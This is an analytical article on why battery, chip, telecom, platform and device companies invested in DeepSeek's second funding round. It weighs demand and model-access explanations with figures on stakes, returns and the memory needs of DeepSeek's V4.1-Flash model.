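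If CATL's side put in only 1.47 billion yuan, a 10% annual return would be about 147 million yuan, less than half the battery profit from one 1-gigawatt site. Over the funds' planned seven-year life, the shares would gain about 1.4 billion yuan with compounding, equal to the battery profit from a little over four such sites. That is still a lot of data centres for one customer, but on these figures the possible profit from battery sales is comparable to the investment return. CATL would also keep all the profit from any battery order, while other investors paid for about 85% of the stake that might help to win it.

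Zeng himself, by contrast, would gain less from battery sales than from a 10% annual return on his DeepSeek investment. Xiamen Ruiting owns 22.04% of CATL, so his share of a 328-million-yuan battery profit would be about 72 million yuan. A 10% return on the 4.0 billion yuan he put into DeepSeek would be 400 million a year. Helping CATL sell batteries could therefore have been at most a minor reason for him to invest that much.

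CATL's filings suggest mixed motives. It said it invested in both funds to expand in the industrial use of AI, find opportunities for business cooperation and earn a reasonable return. Yiyuan's investment fields include the new-energy supply chain, while Shenyuan's are AI, robotics and other new technology, with no mention of energy. Companies tend to write such statements broadly, so these prove little about any one deal.

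The fund contracts give CATL little say. The manager appoints all four members of each fund's investment committee, CATL's side has no veto, and CATL doesn't include the funds in its consolidated accounts. To turn the shareholding into equipment orders, CATL would have to persuade the fund manager as well as Liang.

A month later, on 13 October, CATL took a larger part in another fund, committing 0.4 billion yuan, or 26.64% of the total, according to 观点网's *宁德时代4亿元参投上海时代宸远创投基金 认缴比例26.64%* (2026). The areas it invests in include the overlap of AI and electric power. The same firm manages this fund, but the fund isn't among Chengyan's partners. CATL's interest in AI and power evidently goes beyond DeepSeek.

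### Too early for large orders

财新 reported in August that AI data centres' near-term demand for storage is limited, and described CATL's three recent investments, in Zhongheng, VNET and DeepSeek, as preparation for a market that has yet to take off. The Lingang project fits that assessment, since its 35.776 megawatt-hours of storage are less than a hundredth of the capacity of the four-hour system calculated above. SenseTime, an AI company, also did part of the work itself, developing the software that coordinates computing, electricity prices and storage.

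A long-term investor can accept that. The funds run for seven years and their manager can extend them by two, so an investment made in 2026 could still pay off if demand arrives around 2030. The market researcher TrendForce expects the world's data centres to need 490.7 gigawatts of power capacity by then, 268 gigawatts more than grids will be able to supply, and expects the gap to widen after 2028. 象先志 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data-centre power demand in Asia will grow by about 24% a year between 2023 and 2030.

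These forecasts are weak evidence about DeepSeek. The worst reported shortages are in the United States, where Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company had chips it could not install because it lacked power and ready buildings. In China, the push for storage comes more from green-power targets than from shortages, and a site in Inner Mongolia with a good grid connection might need far less than four hours of storage.

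Elon Musk's companies are the closest example of this strategy. Media outlets have counted about 720 of Tesla's container-sized Megapack batteries in satellite images of the computing site of his AI company, xAI. At roughly 4 megawatt-hours each, they hold nearly 3 GWh, so the four-hour assumption isn't absurd for a very large site. But Musk can make sure xAI buys from Tesla because he runs both companies, while Zeng has no such power over DeepSeek.

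If CATL wanted to secure a buyer of power equipment, VNET was a far better purchase than DeepSeek. CATL's affiliate paid 6.4 billion yuan for more than a third of VNET, which already operates a gigawatt of data centres and decides what equipment goes into them. The three funds paid 10 billion yuan for 1.65% of DeepSeek and got no vote. Having just invested in VNET, CATL also had less need of DeepSeek as a buyer.

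DeepSeek might still help VNET by renting space from it, or help CATL by showing what the next generation of AI data centres will require. Knowing this early could be valuable to a company that designs equipment years ahead. But DeepSeek gave second-round investors little information even about itself, so CATL's engineers would have to learn these requirements by working with DeepSeek's engineers, which doesn't require owning shares.

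### An AI story for CATL's shareholders

字母榜 offers a less flattering explanation, that CATL invested in DeepSeek because it needed to reassure the stock market. CATL's third-quarter revenue was a record 165.2 billion yuan, but net profit grew only 14.5% from a year earlier, after growing 48.5% in the first quarter and 36.5% in the second. Its mainland shares fell 12.03% on the first trading day after the results, to about half their May peak. About two days later, foreign media named CATL as a main investor in DeepSeek's new round.

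The argument is that few companies can get shares in DeepSeek, so owning some makes a battery company look like part of the AI boom. Investors can pay much more for shares in companies they associate with AI. Lenovo, long valued as a low-margin assembler of computers, roughly quadrupled in market value between January and September 2026 as AI brought it new orders. But AI-related sales made up 35% of Lenovo's total in the quarter to June, while CATL has only an investment in DeepSeek so far.

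The weak results can't have prompted either the DeepSeek investment or the agreements for the two large funds. CATL's side had already put about 5 billion yuan into DeepSeek by June, when profit growth was still strong, and it signed the fund agreements on 15 September, before the third quarter had ended. Managers may have seen the slowdown coming, however, and they were clearly worried about the share price by the summer. CATL announced a plan in July to buy back and cancel up to 40 billion yuan of its own shares, 财新 reported.

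CATL also did little to publicise the investment, since it left DeepSeek's name out of the filings. It may have expected the press to supply the name, which soon happened. But the desire for good publicity cannot explain the size of the payment, because Geely got its name on the same list for 1 billion yuan, while Zeng put in four times that from his own company.

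## The case that chipmakers and telecom operators are investing in demand for their own products

DeepSeek's growth could increase sales more directly for chipmakers and telecom operators than for CATL. Every AI server contains memory chips and needs housing and a network connection. The three chip investors paid about 6.7 billion yuan and the two operators paid 11 billion. Demand can explain these investments only if DeepSeek's spending reaches the companies, directly or indirectly, and owning shares makes that spending larger or more certain.

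### Why language models use so much memory

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. A server keeps them in fast memory and reads many of them for every token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. It also keeps a cache of intermediate results so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time it adds a token. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but every conversation needs its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

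High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips packaged beside the AI chip, is the fastest and most expensive place to keep this data. Ordinary DRAM, the server's main working memory, is slower and cheaper. Flash memory is slower still, but it keeps its contents without power, so it suits caches that a user may need again days later.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, shows how much memory a current model needs. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives 552 billion parameters for the main model and another 196 billion for a set of lookup tables called Engram. The dimensions in the report imply that about 544 billion of the 552 billion belong to "experts", blocks of weights, only a few of which the model uses for each token. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, gives 4 bits for each expert weight and 8 for nearly everything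 else. Including the scaling factors stored with the weights, the main model takes up about 300 gigabytes (GB).

| What the server stores | Approximate size | Type of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of the main model | 300 GB | HBM |
| Engram tables | 196 GB | DRAM |
| Cache for one conversation of 100,000 tokens | 0.09 GB | HBM |
| Caches for 10,000 such conversations | 890 GB | HBM |
| The same 10,000 caches with the older V4-Flash | 3,600 GB | HBM |

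The cache figures are based on the 890 bytes per token reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. AI agents easily reach 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, because the result of every search or program they run is added to the conversation. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 GB of HBM, enough to hold the new model and all 10,000 caches, whereas the older model's caches alone would not fit. The server might still be too slow to serve that many users at once.

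The saving is larger on flash drives, where DeepSeek also keeps part of each cache for at least 72 hours. The new model needs an eighth of the drive storage that the previous generation did, according to DeepSeek (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the previous generation's cache for a million tokens was already about 2% of the size a common design requires. In September, DeepSeek began sending requests for its large V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters, until a new Pro version was ready.

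A company that needs less memory per user may still buy as much memory or more, because a cheaper service attracts more use. DeepSeek's service failed briefly twice in one week in early November, and 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) attributes this partly to a surge in use as the company tried out V4.1-Pro on some of its traffic. Still, few companies work harder than DeepSeek to cut their memory use, which weakens the case that a memory maker would invest in it to increase demand for memory.

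### What the chip investors sell

| Company | Connection to the round | Main products | Usual buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GigaDevice | Registered partner, 1.5 billion yuan | NOR flash, microcontrollers, small DRAM chips | Makers of circuit boards and devices |
| Shixi Capital | Its fund is a registered partner, 3.5 billion yuan | None; it invests in the chip industry | None |
| SMIC | Backs the firm whose fund paid 1.67 billion yuan | Manufacturing of chips that others design | Chip designers |
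| CXMT | In The Information's list but not in the register | DRAM | Makers of servers, computers and phones; owners of large data centres |

GigaDevice is best known for NOR flash, which holds the small amount of code a device runs at startup. AI servers contain NOR chips, but these store only megabytes. The drives that hold DeepSeek's caches use high-capacity NAND flash, which GigaDevice doesn't make. GigaDevice also sells what it calls niche DRAM, the older and smaller types found in televisions, routers and cars. A server maker might buy any of these parts, but DeepSeek has little reason to order them itself.

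AI demand affects GigaDevice mainly by raising memory prices. When the largest memory makers switch production to HBM and server DRAM, the older types of memory that GigaDevice sells also become scarce. 何 reports that GigaDevice earned 11.07 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. GigaDevice would gain from such a shortage whichever AI company caused it.

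Shixi's link to DeepSeek's demand is less direct, because most of its holdings benefit only if that demand leads someone to build or expand a chip factory. It was an early investor in Hwatsing, whose polishing machines every DRAM production line needs. According to 投中网, it also joined a 2-billion-yuan round this year for a company combining stacked DRAM with computing.

SMIC makes chips that other companies design, so DeepSeek could become a direct customer only by designing its own chip. Otherwise, DeepSeek's spending reaches SMIC through a company such as Huawei, which designs AI chips and has SMIC make them. It is also unclear how much of the 1.67 billion yuan came from SMIC, because funds like the one that invested it usually raise money from others too.

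CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the company DeepSeek could most plausibly buy from directly. A data centre owner can order DRAM for its servers itself or leave that to the server maker. But an AI chip's manufacturer buys the HBM and builds it into the chip's package, so if CXMT sells HBM for DeepSeek's chips, its customer will be a chip company.

### Whether CXMT invested

According to 智东西, The Information listed both CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors but gave no amount for either. The register lists only GigaDevice and Shixi's fund.

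邹 reported in August that Shixi planned to invest about 5 billion yuan and that GigaDevice had obtained about 1.5 billion of that allocation. GigaDevice eventually registered under its own name. The two calculated payments match that split, so their 5 billion total is not a coincidence. Two investors close to Shixi also told 邹 that Zhu had overall control of its DeepSeek investment.

Zhu founded and chairs both GigaDevice and CXMT, which are close but don't have the same owners. In 2016 he tried to take GigaDevice into DRAM by buying another memory company for 6.5 billion yuan. When that deal failed, he agreed with an investment company owned by the city of Hefei to develop DRAM there, and the project became CXMT.

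GigaDevice said in May that it owned 1.8% of CXMT and had no significant influence over it, according to 观点网's *兆易创新：持有长鑫科技股份仅占其总股本1.8%* (2026). It added that the change in value from CXMT's stock market listing would not directly affect its net profit. Zhu separately holds 51% of a Hefei partnership that 投中网 describes as an important early investor in CXMT. Extra orders for CXMT would therefore benefit Zhu more than GigaDevice's other shareholders.

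GigaDevice is the largest investor in at least two of Shixi's funds, but the connection isn't visible in Shixi's ownership either. Its largest owner, with 46.15%, is a different man, Zhu Zheng, and two partnerships hold the rest.

The fund that bought DeepSeek shares is a third one, Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1. "Zhaoyi" is GigaDevice's Chinese name, which suggests that GigaDevice is involved but doesn't show who invested in the fund. GigaDevice's filing of 20 July, *关于参与投资私募股权投资基金的进展公告* (2026), lists seven private funds in which the company had invested, with commitments totalling 1.609 billion yuan. The list includes the two older Shixi funds but not the Hangzhou fund. However, talks on DeepSeek's second round had only just begun, so GigaDevice could have joined the fund later.

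So CXMT may be one of the fund's limited partners, as may Zhu himself or the state investment platform from Hefei. Alternatively, The Information's sources may have treated Zhu's companies as one investor. CXMT's usual investments make its participation somewhat less likely. According to 何, CXMT's investment arms support local suppliers of equipment, materials and parts because a factory owner fears losing access to them, while GigaDevice looks outside its business for new sources of growth. An investment in DeepSeek fits GigaDevice's pattern better. The evidence supports a payment of 5 billion yuan by investors around Zhu, but it doesn't establish how much, if any, came from CXMT.

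Liang's hedge fund business has also invested in CXMT, through 194 investment products that bought about 175 million yuan of its shares when it listed in July. Those shares gained more than 820 million yuan in value by the end of the first day. 何 mentions this alongside other cases of business acquaintances investing in one another. It is weak evidence of an exchange of favours, because the shares came from a tranche open to qualified institutions in general and the purchase was less than 4% of what Zhu's side put into DeepSeek.

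### Insurance against a fall in memory demand

何 describes the investment as insurance on the next ten years of demand for CXMT and GigaDevice. Large models need computing power, which requires memory, and Zhu has bought part of a company that creates demand for memory. Most of his earlier investments were in businesses that help produce chips, whereas DeepSeek uses them.

Memory companies have good reason to worry about demand. They build capacity when prices are high, and prices collapse when the new supply arrives all at once. In the 2023 downturn, GigaDevice's net profit fell by more than 90%, to 160 million yuan. 何 quotes Zhu comparing a company to a pig and capital to wings that keep it from falling when the wind stops.

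In 2026, however, memory was in short supply worldwide, and CXMT's and GigaDevice's profits were soaring. A supplier that can sell everything it makes gains little from one more customer, and DeepSeek isn't a very large one. 邹 relays a press report that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure from January to July, including chips, other equipment and rented servers. Only part of that spending was on memory, and the total is about what GigaDevice alone earned in profit in nine months.

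An investment meant to protect against the next downturn would need to secure orders or produce cash when memory sales fall. The two registered partners around Zhu have a combined look-through stake of about 0.83% and no vote, so they can't make DeepSeek order anything. They probably can't sell their shares before late 2029 either, which would be too late to raise cash if memory prices collapse in 2027 or 2028.

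Worse, if the AI boom ends, which is the most common fear about AI, companies and consumers would spend less on it, and DeepSeek's shares and the memory business would probably lose value together. Insurance is supposed to pay when its owner suffers a loss, but Zhu would lose money on both, so the stake adds to his risk in that case.

The investment does protect Zhu against a different danger, that AI thrives but needs much less memory. Nvidia lost nearly US$600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model led investors to doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips. Another such advance could hurt memory makers and make DeepSeek more valuable, and V4.1-Flash's small cache shows that DeepSeek is trying to reduce memory use. This is a better argument than 何's for seeing the investment as insurance, but the protection is modest. If DeepSeek doubled in value,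 Zhu's side would gain 5 billion yuan, less than half of GigaDevice's nine-month profit.

投中网 calls the investment an industrial investor's judgement about the next cycle rather than a financial one, and says Zhu can offer DeepSeek a secure domestic supply of memory. That supply would be very valuable to DeepSeek in a shortage, but this better explains why Liang would want Zhu as an investor than why Zhu would invest.

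GigaDevice, at least, could easily afford the investment. The 1.5 billion yuan it paid is roughly five weeks of its 2026 profit and 8% of the approximately 18.9 billion yuan in cash it had at the end of September. A company with that much cash at the top of a cycle could reasonably invest this amount in an AI company without expecting any orders in return.

### How far DeepSeek runs on Chinese chips

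How much DeepSeek's growth helps Chinese chipmakers depends on whose AI chips it uses. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and South Korean and American companies supply their high-bandwidth memory. SMIC therefore earns nothing from an Nvidia server, and CXMT gets at most an order for ordinary DRAM. A Huawei server uses processors made by SMIC and gives Chinese memory makers a better chance of supplying the memory.

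Chinese chips have been easier to use for running finished models than for training new ones. When DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V3.2 model in September 2025, Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon announced support for it the same day. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run models.

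The design of V4.1-Flash keeps both options open. Chips differ in which compact number formats they can calculate with directly. For one part of the model, DeepSeek chose a standard 4-bit format that many kinds of chips support. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that other formats were more accurate in its experiments, so DeepSeek gave up some accuracy to avoid depending on one supplier.

The model's scaling factors are further evidence of this. According to vLLM, they all use a format called UE8M0, which DeepSeek said in August 2025 was designed for an upcoming generation of Chinese chips. But Nvidia's recent chips also support the format, so its use shows that the model suits Chinese hardware, not that DeepSeek mainly runs the model there.

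DeepSeek's spending suggests that it wants to buy from both Nvidia and Huawei. It reportedly enlarged the round partly because Nvidia servers were getting more expensive, which would hardly matter if it had stopped buying them. It also reportedly plans a data centre with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. If each chip carries 128 GB of HBM, as Huawei's 2025 model does, that data centre alone would need about 20 million GB.

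An order this large is the best support for the demand explanation among the chip investors, especially SMIC. But it would increase SMIC's sales only if SMIC had spare capacity or Huawei had no other buyer for the chips. Huawei would receive the order itself but hasn't visibly invested.

### What the operators can sell

China Mobile and China Telecom have more ways to earn money from DeepSeek. They own data centres, rent out servers with AI chips and sell network connections, so DeepSeek could be their customer. They also sell cloud services to businesses and public bodies, many of which want a language model but don't want to run one, so the operators can resell DeepSeek's models to them.

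A 10% annual return on China Mobile's 8 billion yuan of DeepSeek shares would be 800 million yuan. If China Mobile kept a tenth of DeepSeek's rent as profit, it would need 8 billion yuan of rent a year to earn the same amount. That is over 40% of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending, including chip purchases, which ran at an annual rate of about 19 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026. DeepSeek is also preparing to build its own data centres. Its spending may grow quickly with the new money, but most of the growth would have to go to China Mobile.

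Resale is the more promising business, but it doesn't require owning shares in DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the model without paying. In February 2025 China's industry ministry said all three state operators had connected DeepSeek's open models to their services. China Unicom, which didn't invest, can offer the same published model as the two operators that did.

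China Mobile was already selling AI use by the token before the round. It launched "token packages" in May, according to 每经网's *中国移动上线词元套餐* (2026), and their Chinese name uses the same word as a mobile phone plan. An operator that sells tokens the way it sells data wants a good, cheap model to generate them. V4.1-Flash suits this well because its smaller cache lets the operator serve more customers from each server.

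Owning shares might still give the operators something the licence doesn't, such as early access to new models or DeepSeek's help in adapting them to the operators' own mix of chips. 杨 reports that most industrial investors valued possible cooperation of this kind. But the only upcoming business deals 杨's source mentioned were with internet platforms. Both operators are also state investors, so their reasons may not have been commercial.

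The operators might have reason to buy a stake because their resale business would be hurt if DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, which it could do. Customers who use DeepSeek's model on an operator's cloud don't pay DeepSeek, whose own sales of model access had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures 邹 relays. Shareholders preparing for a stock market listing may want DeepSeek to keep more of that revenue. If DeepSeek restricted its future models, the operators would have to pay for them and would recover part of the cost as shareholders. China Mobile would recover very little, since its look-through stake is only 1.32%, and it couldn't stop the change because it has no vote.

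## The case that platforms and device makers want closer access to the model

The platform companies and the makers of phones, appliances and cars have little to sell to DeepSeek and are more likely to be its customers. Yet they put about 28 billion yuan into the round, slightly more than the power, chip and telecom investors combined. The usual explanation is that AI assistants may come between these companies and the people who use their apps and devices to shop, talk, travel and play. Few of the companies can build a leading model to run their own assistant, so they build ties with a model company that none of their competitors owns.

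### How an assistant could take an app's customers

Someone who orders lunch through Meituan opens the app, scrolls past its recommendations and advertisements, and picks a restaurant. If they ask an AI assistant for noodles instead, the assistant may choose the restaurant and the delivery service. Meituan might still deliver the meal, but the company that runs the assistant could send the order elsewhere or charge Meituan for passing it on.

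Tencent is already considering such a charge. Its president, Martin Lau, discussed it on an investor call on 18 November, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, could charge merchants and service providers for matching their AI agents with those of users. The article gives Meituan as its example of a business that might pay, so Meituan has reason to worry about an assistant from Tencent, a fellow DeepSeek shareholder.

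The response to ByteDance's Doubao assistant shows how widespread this worry is. On certain Nubia phones, the assistant operates other companies' apps by reading the screen and imitating taps. ByteDance gave developers 30 days' notice and a way to opt out. 吕 (2026) reported in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* that the companies behind 151 apps had refused by the time the notice period ended on 14 October. Tencent and companies linked to it accounted for 65 of the apps and Meituan's group for 11, and Xiaohongshu also refused. The list had grown to 166 apps by 22 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026), and the additions included Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy.

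A fear of losing control probably played a part in these refusals. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* cites an analyst at the market researcher IDC who said every company involved wants to keep the initiative for itself. Some of the companies also had other reasons to refuse. 吕 mentions privacy, payment errors and cheating in online games, and several banks are on the list. Alibaba refused on behalf of 23 apps even though it has a leading model and a popular assistant, so a company can want to keep Doubao out without needing DeepSeek's help.

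DeepSeek refused as well. It has its own chatbot app and could become the assistant through which customers reach Meituan. Still, it is a more neutral supplier than Alibaba and ByteDance, the two biggest assistant owners. Alibaba competes with Meituan in food delivery and with Trip.com in travel, while ByteDance's video app Douyin competes with Xiaohongshu and Tencent for people's time. A platform could reasonably prefer to build on DeepSeek's models, but that doesn't settle whether it should also buy DeepSeek's shares.

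### Tencent already had DeepSeek's model

Tencent was late to language models. It launched its first Hunyuan model in September 2023, five months after Alibaba's first, and described it as half-finished, according to 金错刀's *“生死存亡”的腾讯，让马化腾笑不出来了* (2026). In February 2025 Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 to its chatbot, Yuanbao, and to WeChat's search. (象先志 wrongly dates this to early 2026.) Yuanbao topped Apple's chart of free apps in China a few weeks later. Tencent clearly benefited from DeepSeek's model more than a year before it owned any DeepSeek shares.

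The benefit didn't last. In March 2026 Yuanbao had about 57 million monthly users, compared with 345 million for Doubao and 166 million for Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI唱反调's *腾讯算生态、宁德算电表* (2026). Yuanbao gained 8.2 million users in the first quarter, while each of the other two gained 100 million or more. Lau said in November that Yuanbao had not met Tencent's expectations and that Tencent had sharply cut spending on it. Yuanbao fell behind even though it had DeepSeek's model, so it isn't clear that better access to the model would have prevented this.

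| Tencent product | What it is | Reported use | Models behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuanbao | Chatbot app | 57 million monthly users (March) | Hunyuan and DeepSeek |
| WeChat search | Search inside WeChat | – | DeepSeek, added in February 2025 |
| Xiaowei | Assistant inside WeChat | 30 million daily users (November) | WeLM, a small model from WeChat's own team |
| WorkBuddy | Agent for office work | Over 10 million daily users (November) | Many, including other companies' open-weight models |

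Tencent paid as much for DeepSeek shares in the second round as in the first, even though its own models had improved by then, so a lack of good models can't be the main reason it invested. In June 象先志 explained the first investment by saying that Tencent had a billion users but lacked a strong enough model. That was a fair description of Tencent in 2025, but it was out of date by the second round. Tencent rebuilt Hunyuan's infrastructure in February 2026 and then released a major version about every two months. It had released a preview of Hy4 by 28 August, while the second round was still under negotiation. The finished Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on the Agent Arena leaderboard when it came out in November, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026).

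WorkBuddy gives Tencent a better reason to care about DeepSeek. It processes over 100 trillion tokens a day, and Lau said it had become the largest customer of almost all Chinese open-weight models. Presumably these include DeepSeek's. Tencent's most successful new AI product therefore depends partly on other companies' models, and Tencent would suffer if the best of those companies failed or stopped publishing their weights. But WorkBuddy can switch between models, since it already uses almost every Chinese open-weight one. Tencent hasn't said how many of these models it runs on its own servers and how many it pays the developers to run.

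Xiaowei is evidence against this case. WeChat has 1.45 billion monthly users, so Xiaowei could reach more people than any other Tencent assistant, yet it runs on Tencent's own small model. Lau expects that opening it to everyone on WeChat would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did earlier in the year. At that scale, the cost of each answer matters more to Tencent than having the most capable model.

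AI唱反调 describes the investment as a hedge in which Hunyuan serves Tencent's own products while the DeepSeek stake secures "priority participation" if DeepSeek becomes one of a few dominant AI companies. That phrase is the commentator's and doesn't come from any published contract. Tencent's management has expressed a similar fear, though about AI spending in general rather than DeepSeek. *“浪已经杀过来了”，腾讯发文* (郑, 2026) reports that, in staff meeting notes the company published on 16 November, management called AI a matter of survival and said that a company that doesn't invest now may not get the chance to take part later.

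The stake was a cheap hedge for Tencent. 卫夕指北 calculates that Tencent's new AI products lost 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, so the second DeepSeek payment equals about two months of those losses. Tencent's two investments in DeepSeek also equal about 5% of the 397 billion yuan book value of its unlisted shares. Tencent routinely buys minority stakes on this scale, so it may not have needed a special reason to buy one in DeepSeek.

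The hedge works best if Hunyuan falls behind for reasons that don't affect DeepSeek. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted the computing power that overseas data centres may supply to Chinese companies without a licence. Lau said the rule would hinder Hunyuan's training and probably delay the next version, but added that it set back everyone in China, which would include DeepSeek. The rule also came too late to explain the investment.

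### Meituan, NetEase, Trip.com and Xiaohongshu

Meituan has an interest in assistants that order things for people, but it had built one before it invested in DeepSeek. In September 2025 it published LongCat-Flash, an open-weight model with 560 billion parameters, about as many as the main model in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The same month it launched Xiaomei, an assistant that uses Meituan's own model to order food and book restaurants. Meituan might want DeepSeek as a second supplier, but it can offer an assistant without DeepSeek.

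NetEase earns most of its money from games, where a language model can generate dialogue for characters. In February 2025 it connected DeepSeek to a character in the mobile version of its game *Justice*, and its education business, Youdao, adopted R1 alongside its own model. NetEase's Leihuo studio develops *Justice*, and a Leihuo company holds NetEase's second-round stake. This suggests a link between the investment and NetEase's games business, though NetEase may have picked that company for tax or cash reasons.

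Trip.com runs TripGenie, an assistant that plans and books travel, and introduced its own travel model, Wendao, in 2023. To book a trip, an assistant needs current prices and rooms it can reserve, which Trip.com has and DeepSeek lacks. A partnership could therefore make sense for both companies. It is unclear whether Trip.com already relies on DeepSeek's models.

People use Xiaohongshu to get advice from other users on topics such as skincare and which neighbourhood to stay in. A chatbot that summarises this advice could make it unnecessary to open the app. Xiaohongshu has responded with its own assistant, Diandian, which answers questions using users' posts, and in June 2025 it published an open-weight model with 142 billion parameters. As with Trip.com, it is less clear than with NetEase whether Xiaohongshu uses DeepSeek.

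All four companies have developed models, so the claim that few platforms can build one is too strong. The larger expense is keeping up with the leaders. Tencent's quarterly loss on new AI products, most of it from research and development, is about five times Meituan's total payment for DeepSeek shares. Owning a small stake in DeepSeek costs much less than competing with it, but a company that only wants to use a good model can download one for even less.

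### vivo, Midea, Luxshare and Geely

vivo controls the software on its phones, so its assistant can work across apps in the way Doubao does on Nubia's. It has developed its own BlueLM models since 2023 and added DeepSeek's R1 to its assistant in early 2025. A phone maker that lets ByteDance supply the assistant risks becoming merely the manufacturer of ByteDance's device, so vivo has good reason to want a strong model from someone else. However, a better model wouldn't open apps whose owners refuse to let an assistant operate them, and owning shares in the same company as Tencent and Meituan doesn't oblige either of them to cooperate with vivo.

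Midea, which sells connected home appliances, put DeepSeek's model into an air conditioner in 2025 and also has its own household model. A small model can understand most requests to an appliance, so privileged access to a leading model would add little. Midea also owns the robot maker Kuka, which could eventually benefit more from more capable AI, but no public DeepSeek project at Kuka explains the investment.

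The access argument fits Luxshare worst. It assembles phones, earphones and other products for companies such as Apple, and has no major consumer assistant that needs a model. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had chosen Luxshare to assemble one of its planned devices, and Luxshare could hope for similar work from DeepSeek. But that is conjecture, because DeepSeek hasn't announced any hardware. Luxshare also makes cables and connectors for AI servers, so its reasons for investing may be closer to the chip companies' than to vivo's.

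Geely has the best-documented integration of the four. 巨潮WAVE points out that Geely's annual results, published in March 2025, said its Xingrui car model had connected to DeepSeek's open models. The article illustrates the work involved with a passenger who says "I'm a bit cold". A language model can easily understand the words, but the car then has to work out who spoke, which controls that person may use, and whether to change the temperature or ask first. Geely has to build and test these steps itself. It connected DeepSeek's models more than a year before it bought shares, and in the meantime it also worked with StepFun, another Chinese model developer.

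### Nobody needs shares to use the model

The main objection to the access argument is that companies don't need to own shares in DeepSeek to use its models. Tencent, NetEase, vivo, Midea and Geely were all using them in 2025, when DeepSeek had no outside shareholders. A company can run the published weights itself or buy access from DeepSeek or a cloud company. DeepSeek also announced price cuts of up to 60% in September, Yicai reported.

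The platforms' and device makers' investments are large compared with the cost of access to DeepSeek's model. 宋 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek完成史上最大规模融资* that the company's recent sales were running at about US$1 billion, or 6.7 billion yuan, a year. At that rate, the 28 billion yuan these investors put in equals about four years of payments from all of DeepSeek's customers, and Meituan's 3 billion alone equals more than five months.

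This comparison makes the investments look more wasteful than they are, because an investor, unlike a customer, holds shares in return for its money. If the shares were fairly priced, a company gave up only the chance to invest elsewhere and the freedom to sell soon, so even a small business advantage could be enough to justify investing. Supporters of the access argument need to identify such an advantage, and they have suggested several.

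#### Early access to new models

A head start of a few weeks could help vivo prepare a new phone or Tencent adapt WorkBuddy. DeepSeek sometimes works with other companies before a release, since Huawei and Cambricon could not have supported V3.2 on the day it came out without preparation. But this example also weakens the argument that investing brings early access, because neither company is a registered investor and V3.2 came out nine months before the first round. DeepSeek evidently gives early access to companies whose help it needs, but there is no public evidence that it does so for shareholders.

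#### Joint engineering

This explanation has the most support. A person with knowledge of the round told 杨 that some of the internet platforms in it would start business cooperation with DeepSeek. The source didn't name the platforms or the projects, and it seems no such deal had been announced by early December. The investors had appeared in the register only about two weeks before, so an announcement by then would have been early.

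A company also can't get engineering help by downloading the model. DeepSeek has few people for its size, and its engineers can't tune a model for every app, phone and car. 巨潮WAVE argues that when DeepSeek has to choose, it will prefer partners with a long-term stake in the company. This is plausible but so far only an opinion, and the same article says that shares, use of the technology and business cooperation are largely independent of one another. Any cooperation might also have happened without the investment, because a large platform is an attractive partner for DeepSeek.

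The reply is harder to believe as an explanation of the second round because Tencent and NetEase had already become shareholders in June. If being a shareholder brought help from DeepSeek's engineers, they already had it and didn't need to pay another 10 billion and 2.5 billion yuan, respectively, unless a larger stake brought more help. This objection doesn't apply to the companies that joined only in the second round.

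#### Priority when computing is short

DeepSeek seems to run short of capacity at times, since a surge in use reportedly contributed to its two brief failures in early November. A company whose phones or cars depend on DeepSeek's servers would pay something to avoid such failures.

Nothing public suggests that shareholders get priority access to capacity, though. A large customer could ask for guaranteed capacity in an ordinary service contract, which, unlike a shareholding, would oblige DeepSeek to provide it. The customer could also run the published weights on other servers. Tencent needs priority least, since it was renting out some of its own AI chips in the third quarter. The priority argument makes more sense for Midea or Geely than for the platforms, but they too could get capacity from a cloud company.

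#### Influence over what DeepSeek builds

This reply contradicts the terms, which give second-round investors no vote, as 郭 notes. Investors could still have informal influence, especially Tencent, which could offer DeepSeek access to WeChat's users. But that influence would come from owning WeChat, which Tencent did before it bought any shares.

The investors might even be worse off with real influence. 巨潮WAVE observes that if one carmaker could steer DeepSeek's products, other carmakers would reconsider relying on them. DeepSeek would lose customers and its shares would lose value. The same applies to Tencent and Meituan. DeepSeek appeals to these companies partly because none of their competitors controls it, which is only possible if they don't control it either.

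#### Keeping a rival out

Geely and vivo invested in DeepSeek while their rivals Xiaomi and BYD, a larger carmaker than Geely, didn't, but excluding rivals was probably not the purpose. Buying shares didn't give Geely any right to exclude BYD, and DeepSeek, rather than its existing investors, decided whom to admit. BYD can also use the same published models as Geely. The investors didn't need to stop ByteDance or Alibaba from taking over DeepSeek either, because Liang's votes already made a takeover impossible without his consent.

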